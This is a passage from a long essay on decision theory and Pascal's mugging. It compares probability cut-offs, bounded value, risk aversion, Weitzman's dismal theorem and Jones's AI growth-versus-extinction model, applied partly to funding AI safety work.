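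Monton's main reason for having a cut-off is that people live only once. A gambler who takes the same long shot millions of times can expect the rare wins to make up for the losses, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose. But a single gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success will almost certainly fail too, so this reason doesn't explain why anyone should start ignoring probabilities at one in a million, let alone at 1 in 2 quadrillion.

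Regulators have a similar practice, which they call *de minimis* after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer to set limits on carcinogenic drug residues in meat. These levels apply to each exposed person, however, and a risk too small to matter to any one person can still matter to whoever is responsible for all of them. If all 330 million Americans ran the full one-in-a-million lifetime risk, about 330 of them would get cancer as a result. Kosonen gives the example of someone at a celebration firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

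### One grant and three versions of the rule

Suppose humanity has a 5 percent chance of going extinct in the next hundred years, a grant would lower that chance by 1 in 10 million, and the funder ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the grant would save 800 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. About 33 of those lives would be American, so at $10 million per life, the grant would be worth $330 million in a US cost-benefit test.

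Under *naive discounting*, the funder lists the possible outcomes, crosses out those with a probability below the cut-off, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the list contains only "extinction" and "survival", both stay and the funder counts the grant's full benefit. But the funder could list extinction on each day of the century separately. Each entry would then have a probability of about 1.4 in a million, just enough to stay. If the funder lists extinction by the hour, each entry has a probability of about 1 in 17 million, and the funder crosses out all of them. The funder then treats survival as certain and the grant as worthless, even though the danger hasn't changed.

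Kosonen considers treating outcomes as separate only when one is better than another. This doesn't fix the rule, because extinction on a Tuesday is slightly better than extinction the day before: everyone gets an extra day. The funder would then have to list extinction on each day separately. The probability for each day could fall below the cut-off, so the funder could ignore extinction however high the total risk was.

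Naive discounting also gives bad advice about simple gambles. A free lottery ticket with a 1 in 2 million chance of a fortune comes out exactly as good as no ticket. The obvious repair is to use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Take a cut-off of 3 percent and two gambles:

| | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 50% | 1% | 49% |
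| Second gamble | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The second gamble is the same as the first, except that in 1 case out of 100 it pays $100 instead of $10. If we ignore the $100 prizes and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the first gamble is worth $5.05 (50/99 × $10) and the second is worth $5 (49/98 × $10). The rule therefore ranks the first gamble above the second, rather than tying them, even though the first is never better and sometimes worse.

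*State discounting* applies the cut-off to situations instead of outcomes. The grant involves three situations: humanity goes extinct whether or not the funder pays (a probability of just under 5 percent), humanity survives either way (95 percent), or humanity survives only if the funder pays (1 in 10 million). The funder ignores the third situation, and the grant changes nothing in the other two, so it is worth nothing and buying a single mosquito net would be better.

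This version applies the cut-off to the difference-making probability, the one that Thornley says should matter, but it has serious faults. One is that, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*, people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If both probabilities were below the cut-off, a grant that cuts the risk by 1 in 2 million would be no better than one that cuts it by 1 in 10 million. The funder could again use the ignored probabilities as a tie-breaker. But if the difference between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 10 million is a good reason to prefer one grant to another, it is hard to see why the difference between 1 in 2 million and zero is no reason to prefer a grant to doing nothing.

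State discounting can also make preferences circular. In another of Kosonen's examples, the cut-off is 2 percent and a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise. Ticket B always pays $10. Ticket C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

- A beats B, because a 2 percent chance just reaches the cut-off and makes A worth $20.
- B beats C, because C's 1 percent chance of $1,000 falls below the cut-off, which leaves $10 against $1.
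- C beats A. The tickets pay the same on a 1, A pays more on a 2, and C pays more on everything else. Drawing a 1 and drawing a 2 are now separate situations with a probability of 1 percent each, so both drop out, which leaves $1 against nothing.

Someone with these preferences would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and could keep paying forever. Comparing each ticket only with having no ticket avoids this cycle, but Kosonen shows that the funder may then choose an option that is worse in one situation and better in none.

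*Tail discounting* avoids both faults. Kosonen takes the method from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The funder orders all possible outcomes from worst to best, then removes one millionth of the total probability from each end. If extinction is the worst outcome, this lowers its probability from 5 percent to 4.9999 percent. The grant lowers the remaining probability by 1 in 10 million, and its full effect counts. Dividing extinction into separate outcomes by the day or hour it happens makes no difference, because the order stays the same.

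Extinction can remain after the trimming even when it is very improbable. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance of a future worse than extinction, perhaps because suffering outweighs everything good in it, then extinction isn't among the worst outcomes that are trimmed. Kosonen thinks such futures are likely enough to count, as are futures better than extinction.

Tail discounting can remove an extraordinarily good future from the calculation. If the cut-off is one in a million, a funder who gives Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives a lower probability than that can leave them out. But a funder who gives them a probability of 2 in a million removes only half of it, which still leaves 10⁴⁶ expected lives.

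### The mugger who changes his offer

All three versions rule out accepting the offer from Bostrom's mugger, who promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days at odds of 10 quadrillion to one. They give different results for the stranger in Thornley's story, who offers to influence God's coin toss between heaven and hell.

| Version | The grant | Bostrom's mugger | God's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Full credit or none, depending on how the funder describes extinction | Refuse | Pay, if heaven and hell are single outcomes |
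| State discounting | No credit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tail discounting | Full credit | Refuse | Pay |

Heaven and hell each have a probability of about one half, so neither is in a tail. Tail discounting therefore gives full weight to the stranger's tiny chance of turning the coin, and reaches the same answer as ordinary expected value. A mugger could exploit this by offering to make a likely catastrophe very slightly less likely, instead of promising an enormous but improbable reward.

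Tail discounting may not rule out even the offer from Bostrom's mugger. Kosonen observes that if Pascal already thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, an outcome as good as 1,000 quadrillion happy days is no longer in the tail, so the mugger's offer counts again. A version of tail discounting that ranks gains and losses relative to doing nothing would reject both muggers' offers. But it would also ignore the grant's chance of saving the world, because that is an extreme gain with a probability of only 1 in 10 million.

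Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of Nicolausian discounting either gives verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was supposed to prevent or produces circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help. Tail discounting's verdict on God's coin and state discounting's verdict on the three tickets fit the two halves of this dilemma.

### Whether AI safety spending clears the bar

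In her last chapter, which also appeared as *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen argues that cut-offs do not defeat the case for protecting the long-term future, and she defends this view against three objections.

The first is that extinction itself is too improbable to consider. She replies that published estimates are far above any sensible cut-off. Even on a very conservative estimate, the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 in 1,000.

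A second objection is that once a funder ignores space settlement and digital minds, the future is too small to matter much. Kosonen tests this with a donor who has $10,000. Spending it on mosquito nets would save about 2.5 lives. Spending it on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion on her figures, which would save 0.8 of a life among the 8 billion people now alive. For AI safety to do better than nets on future lives alone, the future needs to contain at least 25 billion people. If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, that requires humanity to last only 182 years beyond the next century.

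She calculates that we can expect this if the risk of extinction is no more than 0.38 percent a year. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century comes to about 0.18 percent a year. So the case for AI safety over mosquito nets doesn't depend on 10⁵² lives, or even on settlements on Mars. The case for the other causes she considers depends on a much longer future, about 900,000 years for preventing pandemics and 600 million for detecting asteroids.

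That answer works only if the donor can count a 1 in 10 billion reduction at all. The third objection is that one donor's chance of making a difference may be too small to count. Kosonen responds by looking at what many donors could do together. She says that $1 billion of spending on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the one-in-a-million cut-off.

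The figure is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which assumes that the money averts 1 percent of a 0.1 percent risk. Kosonen calls it conservative, since the median expert in a survey published in 2018 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the same $1 billion would lower the chance of that outcome by 1 in 2,000. But the survey did not measure how much of the risk the money could avert. The 1 percent is a judgement, and if the true share were a twentieth of 1 percent, even the whole $1 billion would lower a 0.1 percent risk by only 1 in 2 million, which is below the cut-off.

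The choice of cut-off matters just as much, because a funder could reach almost any conclusion about AI safety by choosing among cut-offs that serious people have defended. A risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 passes Condorcet's cut-off but fails Buffon's. Even the $10,000 donation easily passes Monton's, and so does the same donation to pandemic prevention, which has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making a difference.

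A project that passes a cut-off can still cost too much. At $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, a basis point of risk reduction costs $10 billion, about three times the price at which Sempere starts to suspect a Pascal's mugging. Kosonen means the 1 in 100,000 as a minimum, so the real price may be much lower, but a funder would need better evidence than her multiplication to know that.

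### Ten thousand donors

The reply to the third objection depends on adding up the effects of many donors. Suppose that 10,000 people can each fund a separate project that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Together they would lower it by 1 in 1,000, which would save 8 million people in expectation. Under state discounting with a cut-off of one in a million, each donor's project counts for nothing, so they all keep their money and the group loses a reduction a thousand times larger than the cut-off.

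In Kosonen's version, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. With a billion independent missiles, each with a 1 in a billion chance, the chance that at least one hits is about 63 percent. But if everyone applies the cut-off to their own missile, no one launches and the asteroid hits Earth.

A single funder can make the same mistake. To meet Sempere's strictest price, the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had to lower the risk by about 8 in 10 million. A funder who applied a one-in-a-million cut-off to each of the fund's 820 grants would have approved none of them, although together they would have had to lower the risk by 6.5 basis points. Monton and Smith would have the funder judge similar choices together. That is sensible, but the funder must still decide how many grants belong in the group, and a large enough group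 will pass almost any cut-off.

Kosonen extends this idea to different people. For cut-offs to avoid disasters like the asteroid, each person has to ask whether everyone together has a reasonable chance of making a difference. She offers several possible justifications, including that members of a group might inherit its reasons to act, and that one donor's decision might be evidence of what similar donors will do. She admits it is unclear who belongs to the group. If distant aliens count, what we should do about our asteroid could depend on how many of them face asteroids of their own.

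A reader of *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's paper, objects that someone who cares only about results has no reason to consider the group, because a donor controls only their own money and the group's probability describes a set of choices that no one person can make. Kosonen can accept this, because her argument covers both cases. If donors should consider the group, their joint chance is large enough to count. If they shouldn't, cut-offs lead whole groups to disaster, which is a good reason to give them up.

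The second branch is the stronger one. In the example of the 10,000 donors, each project lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million whatever the others do, so each donor who refuses because of the cut-off gives up 800 lives in expectation. Showing this loss doesn't require a theory of groups. But the argument removes only one objection to funding AI safety, and it doesn't show that any particular donation lowers the risk. As Kosonen notes, it also doesn't apply where contributions don't add up, as when many people pay the same mugger.

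### Paying to lose a choice

Even tail discounting, the most defensible version, has a flaw that someone could exploit for money. Kosonen calls it the Independence Money Pump, after the axiom of independence in decision theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one thing to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, as long as what you get otherwise is the same in both cases.

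In a version of her example, the cut-off is 1 percent and a player holds a gamble with a 98 percent chance of paying $1 and a 2 percent chance of leading to a fair coin toss, which wins her $1 or loses her $1 million. Overall, she has a 99 percent chance of winning $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. Tail discounting removes the loss, so she values the gamble at $1.

Now suppose that if the coin toss comes up, she has the right to walk away with nothing. She knows she would use it, because the chance of losing $1 million would then be 50 percent, too high to ignore. Her gamble is therefore a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of nothing. When she removes 1 percent from each end, she is left with 97 parts of $1 to 1 part of nothing. That is worth about 99 cents, so having the right to avoid a ruinous bet makes the gamble worth about a cent less to her.

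A stranger offers to take that right away and charge her half a cent. She accepts, because 99.5 cents is more than 99, and is now committed to the coin toss. If she had kept the right and not used it, she would have had the same gamble and been half a cent richer whatever happened.

She could avoid the payment by deciding in advance to go through with the coin toss and sticking to that decision. Kosonen considers and rejects this policy, called resolute choice. If the 2 percent event happened, the player would have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million in order to win $1, when she could walk away at no cost. The possible loss could be any size, because under the rule she ignored it when she made the plan.

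The mistake behind this trade could have serious consequences, even though few funders will ever be offered the trade and a funder might reasonably ignore a loss of half a cent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a laboratory will see a particular warning sign in the next year, and that if it does, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe unless a trained team can respond. Today the risk is 1 in 10 million, so a funder who ignores anything below one in a million will not pay to train the team. Once the warning sign appears, the risk is a hundred times the cut-off, and the same funder would pay a great deal for a trained team, but there is no longer time to train one. Preparing for emergencies usually means spending money while the danger is still improbable, which is when a cut-off is most likely to rule out the spending.

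### When the probability is a guess

Most of these objections assume that the person ignoring a probability knows what it is. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* (2024) defends cut-offs for cases where nobody knows the probability. It distinguishes known chances, such as those of a fair coin, from probabilities that express someone's uncertainty about how the world works. The probability that a mugger is honest, or that a grant prevents an AI catastrophe, is of the second kind. The paper leaves open whether anyone should round down a known chance.

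In this argument, evidence is like a measuring instrument. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about improbable events is often just as coarse. If a person can tell only that a probability lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, they can rationally treat it as zero.

The cut-off is less arbitrary if it depends on the quality of the evidence. An airline has millions of flights on record and can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a risk ten times smaller, so it shouldn't round either down to zero. A funder considering an AI safety grant probably can't distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100,000, so the cut-off for that grant would be well above one in a million.

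But if the evidence can't distinguish 1 in 10 million from zero, and can't distinguish it from 1 in 100,000 either, coarse evidence alone is no reason to round down rather than up. Rethink Priorities concedes that the asteroid is a hard case for this reason. Launching a missile that was never going to work would waste some money, but everyone would die if we failed to launch one that would have worked. The essay's best reply is that people may choose any probability in the range the evidence allows for practical reasons, and here they have good reason to choose a high one.

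That reply supports launching the missile, but if a larger stake is a reason to choose a higher probability from the range, the mugger can influence the probability by raising his offer. The essay is more convincing about cases where an action could cause harm as well as prevent it. In its example, the missile has a 1 in a billion chance of success but also a 1 in 5 billion chance of being seized by a terrorist who would use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth. When several such possibilities favour different choices, the answer depends on tiny differences that nobody can estimate, so it is reasonable to ignore all of those possibilities. Many AI safety grants are closer to this case, since work meant to reduce the danger might also speed up the technology.

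Uncertainty about tiny probabilities can also be a reason to take them more seriously. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider scientific arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Any such argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

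P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Someone who rounds the reported figure down to zero ignores this larger risk. A funder who wants a cut-off should therefore apply it to the total risk, including the risk from possible errors, and fewer catastrophes will then fall below it.

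The same correction doesn't automatically increase the value of a grant. When a report puts the probability of a danger close to zero, the true probability can't be much lower, so allowing for errors mostly raises the estimate. But when an applicant says that a project will lower the risk by 1 in 10 million, an error could mean that the project does much more, nothing, or harm. The correction also does little to raise the probability that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise. Pascal is far more likely to have made a mistake in his estimate than the mugger is to keep his promise, but hardly any of the possible mistakes would mean that this stranger has magic powers and will use them to reward Pascal for his wallet.

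## Putting a limit on how much an outcome can count

A cut-off deals with Pascal's mugger by discarding his tiny probability. A funder can instead keep every probability and adopt *bounded value*, under which no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. A small enough probability then makes a claim unimportant, however many lives the claimant says are at stake.

### One formula and two claims

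Suppose a funder measures how bad it is for N people to die with the formula

badness = 1 − exp(−N/K),

where K is a number of deaths that the funder chooses. Badness starts at 0 and rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. While N is much smaller than K, badness is close to N/K, so twice as many deaths are about twice as bad. The table uses a K of 10 billion.

| Deaths | Badness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
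| 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 8 billion | 0.55 |
| 20 billion | 0.86 |
| 100 billion | 0.99995 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1, for all practical purposes |
| 10⁵⁴ | 1, for all practical purposes |

A claimant now offers a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting 10¹⁶ deaths. Under the limit, those deaths have a total badness of 1, so the expected benefit is 1 in 10 billion, which equals the badness of a single death. The funder should therefore pay about as much as they would to save one person for certain. They should pay the same amount if the claimant raises the number of deaths to 10⁵⁴. Without the limit, the first offer would be worth a million lives and the second 10⁴⁴.

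A small chance p of averting any number of deaths is worth at most about p × K certain lives, where K is the limit. Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, and a chance that small is worth at most about a millionth of a life. The last section's grant, with its 1 in 10 million chance of averting extinction, counts for about 550 lives instead of 800. If the funder also counts future people who would never exist as deaths, the figure rises to at most 1,000.

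Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two views that the formula can express. The first is a limit on value, so that once enough people have died, further deaths make the outcome hardly any worse. The second is a limit on utility, the number a person uses to choose between uncertain prospects. Someone who holds the second view can agree that every death is equally bad, but won't weigh risks in proportion to the number of deaths.

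Both views lead to the same choices but need different defences. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, because extra years of miserable life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Ordinary utilitarianism also sets no limit, since it treats helping a thousand people as a thousand times as good as helping one. Someone who limits utility instead doesn't have to make any claim about how bad the deaths are, but has to explain why their decisions should ignore nearly all of a loss they admit is real.

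### What the limit costs

If K is 10 billion, raising a disaster's death toll from 100 billion to 10⁵⁴ adds about as much badness as 450,000 deaths in an otherwise safe world. The rule also ranks a 99 percent chance of 10⁵⁴ deaths as less bad than the certain death of 50 billion people, because the first has an expected badness of 0.99 and the second has a badness of 0.993.

The rule also causes problems with smaller numbers of deaths. For any N, it ranks a 50 percent chance of 2N deaths as better than N certain deaths, because the second N deaths count for less than the first. The certain death of 4 billion people has a badness of 0.33, while a coin toss that kills either 8 billion or nobody has an expected badness of 0.28. A funder following the rule would accept up to a 60 percent chance of killing everyone alive to avoid the certain death of half. Many people would choose the certain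 deaths, since survivors could rebuild. A funder who counts the lost future as deaths would agree with them, because extinction would then have a badness of 1, but would still prefer the gamble when extinction isn't a possible outcome.

Limits on how much good outcomes can count make people too cautious. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on bad outcomes even harder to accept, because those limits encourage people to gamble with disasters.

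A larger K makes these problems less severe at ordinary scales, but it also lets a claimant gain more from a tiny probability. With K at 10¹⁶, a 1 in 10 billion chance could be worth up to a million lives. No observation can settle which K is right. The funder could choose K by asking what chance of 8 billion deaths is as bad as 4 billion deaths for certain. An answer of 60 percent implies a K of about 10 billion, and an answer of 51 percent implies about 100 billion. Few people have intuitions precise enough to tell those answers apart, yet the second lets a claimant gain up to ten times as much. Anyone whose answer is 50 percent or lower can't use the formula.

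### Deaths in another galaxy

A limit can also make a decision depend on things the funder can't affect. If the world is already near the limit, nothing anyone does can make it much better or worse. Beckstead and Thomas object that wonderful things that happened in remote galaxies long ago can't make it unimportant to greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty.

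The exponential formula escapes part of this objection. If B people will die whatever the funder does, saving N others reduces badness by

exp(−B/K) × (1 − exp(−N/K)).

The first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one is best. This holds even if nobody knows B, as long as B is independent of whatever determines how the funder's options turn out. Other formulas with a limit don't have this property. If badness is N/(N + K), with K still at 10 billion, saving 1 billion people for certain is better than a 1 in 6 chance of saving 8 billion. But if another 100 billion people are going to die anyway, the 1 in 6 chance is better.

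The solution works only if the funder compares lives with lives. If 200 billion people die elsewhere, the first factor is about 1 in 500 million, so a funder who measures money on a separate scale would pay 500 million times less to save each person here.

It also fails when the distant deaths and the local outcome depend on the same event. Suppose a coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, a disaster kills 200 billion people in another galaxy, and a billion people here face death. If it lands tails, the other galaxy is safe and ten people here face death. Before the toss, the funder can protect either the billion or the ten. Under the rule, a billion deaths on top of 200 billion add only as much badness as two deaths on their own, so the funder should protect the ten. If a separate coin decided what happened in the other galaxy, the rule would favor protecting the billion. Beckstead and Thomas's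 example has the same structure as the single-coin case, because the distant lives exist in exactly the cases where the larger benefit would occur.

Such links can make a limit favour long shots, which it was supposed to discourage. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. They must choose between a modest benefit to everyone alive if the records are true and a modest benefit to only a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, the world's value is already near the limit, so further benefits barely count. Under the limit, the better choice may therefore be to help the few people in the unlikely case that the records are false.

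### Why risk aversion doesn't set a limit

Someone who rejects the mugger's offer might say they are averse to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility formalises this attitude without changing how good any outcome is. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) explains the theory with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

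In Buchak's theory, a risk function R converts probabilities into weights. A gamble that yields u with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth R(p) × u. If the birdwatcher squares her probabilities, the one-half chance of seeing 100 species gets a weight of a quarter, so the second reserve is worth 25 and she goes to the first.

Squaring turns a 1 in 10 billion chance into a weight of 1 in 10²⁰. A claimant who once had to promise more than 10¹⁰ lives to outweigh one certain life now has to promise more than 10²⁰, but a promise of 10⁵⁴ is still worth 10³⁴ lives. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, any other risk function has the same problem, because the theory gives every positive probability a positive weight. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough stake can make up for any positive weight, however small.

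Risk aversion makes a threat more persuasive because the theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. With squared probabilities, a worst outcome with a small probability p gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2p. When Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill the people in his simulation, the threat therefore gets roughly twice the weight it otherwise would.

Pettigrew applies the theory to human extinction. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and considers four possible futures.

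| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, raise it by the same amount, or do nothing. The other three probabilities adjust in proportion. Under expected utility, lowering the probability of extinction is easily the best choice and adds about a billion happy years in expectation, because the happiest future is 100 times as likely as the most miserable one.

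Now suppose the donor is moderately risk-averse and raises probabilities to a power of about 1.5. With this much risk aversion, the birdwatcher would accept a guaranteed 35 or so species in place of the even chance of 100. The happiest future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, and the most miserable gets 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, but the added misery now counts for more than the added happiness. Under the theory, hastening a painless extinction therefore ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above preventing extinction.

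Pettigrew argues that this could apply even to people who aren't risk-averse, because anyone choosing for others should give extra weight to the cautious. He imagines a climber leading eight roped hikers towards a dangerous summit. Five would accept the danger and three wouldn't, and he thinks she should turn back. But he doesn't tell readers to hasten extinction. He expects many to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist view of value or with judging acts by their consequences, and he remains agnostic himself.

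A limit on utility reverses his result. If the exponential formula applies to good and bad futures alike, with K at 10¹¹ happy years, the four values become 1, 0.63, almost 0 and −1. The most likely future is then worth more than half as much as the happiest one, instead of a hundred-millionth as much. Even with the same risk aversion, the benefit of making that future more likely outweighs the added chance of misery by about six million to one. The original ranking depends on giving enormous values to very improbable futures, and risk aversion alone does not prevent that.

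### The dismal theorem

Economists faced a similar problem when debating climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. Under certain assumptions, the answer is infinite, a result he calls the "dismal theorem".

He uses a standard utility function in which an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. If risk aversion is set to 2, a common choice, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. If their consumption fell to zero, the value of an extra dollar would be infinite.

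The other assumption concerns what people can learn about disasters. Suppose future growth follows a bell curve, and people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters. Once Weitzman allows for errors in that estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability of a very large fall in the logarithm of consumption then shrinks only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially with it. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of the extra dollar is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

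Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which limits how bad an outcome can be. He ties this floor to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, or in this case the end of civilisation. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption, and an extra dollar at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. If survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is 0.1 percent and an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much. He thinks the true figure for civilisation is very large but admits that nobody knows it. The answer can depend heavily on that figure, much as the most a claimant can gain depends on K.

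The economist William Nordhaus objects to the assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under that assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He considers it more realistic to treat such a disaster as extremely but not infinitely bad, as a limit does.

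Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite.

His evidence about how fat the tail is seems weaker. He studied falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and concluded that the dismal theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. But his formula uses the exponent of the cumulative distribution as though it were the exponent of the density, which is one lower. Correcting this lowers the threshold to 3. For the very worst disasters, his estimates imply a threshold of about 2.3, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses. The sample also contains no worldwide collapse, and a ruined country, unlike a ruined world, can get outside help.

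Nordhaus had made an earlier version of this critique, and Weitzman answered it in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He noted that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own climate model. If that choice can produce extreme results, the moderate policies Nordhaus recommends also depend on untested assumptions about disasters. Even without uncertainty, treating climate damage as a separate loss instead of a percentage of output makes the model's recommended emissions cuts much deeper.

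An infinite willingness to pay is a good reason to reject a utility function, but rejecting it doesn't settle which finite limit to use. Nordhaus has so far found no convincing case in which the dismal theorem applies, but he still wants analysts to watch for one. He includes "robotic enslavement" among the more exotic possibilities.

### Promises of unlimited wealth

So far the claimants have mostly threatened disasters, but someone can also use the promise of an enormous benefit to justify creating a risk. Charles Jones, whose later model of safety spending appeared above, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth from AI. A journal published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.

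In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction reaches about 1 in 3. If utility has an upper limit and risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a 2 percent annual risk, they shouldn't start the AI in either case. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

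His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. It also includes a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
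| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, which is Pascal's mugging with economic growth as the reward.

The 7.1 percent figure shows how the limit changes the answer. Jones values a year of life today at six years' consumption. With risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year is 6 now and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so infinite wealth is worth at most a 1 in 7 chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent. A company can't raise the acceptable risk above that level by promising a thousand times more wealth.

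Longer lives are the exception. In the last two columns of the table, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With risk aversion of 2, people should then accept a risk of about 30 percent. Once people are rich, extra consumption makes each year only slightly better, but extra years add up without such a limit.

The exception grows when Jones lowers the discount rate enough to give distant generations much more weight. Without any medical progress, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys more value. If medical progress lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones limits how good a year of life can be but not the number of years, so a claimant can still inflate a promise by adding longer lives or more people. To prevent that, a funder would have to limit the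 total value of all the lives, as the formula with K does for deaths.

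## Why every rule gives something up

Cut-offs and limits both lead to strange choices, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that no other rule avoids every problem. Any way of ranking gambles must do at least one of three things: accept any odds, however long, for a large enough gain; turn down enormous gains to avoid a slight extra risk; or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

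### The devil's trades

Imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. You make 50,000 trades in all.

| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
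|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 700 | 10^700 | About 50% |
| 13,800 | 10^13,800 | About 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Predictably, you die that night. Yet each trade looked excellent, because it offered ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk.

Someone might object that extra years eventually stop mattering to one person. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the argument therefore uses tickets that save other people, each saving ten times as many as the one before. Every trade raises the expected number of lives saved almost tenfold, so it is much harder to say where to stop trading.

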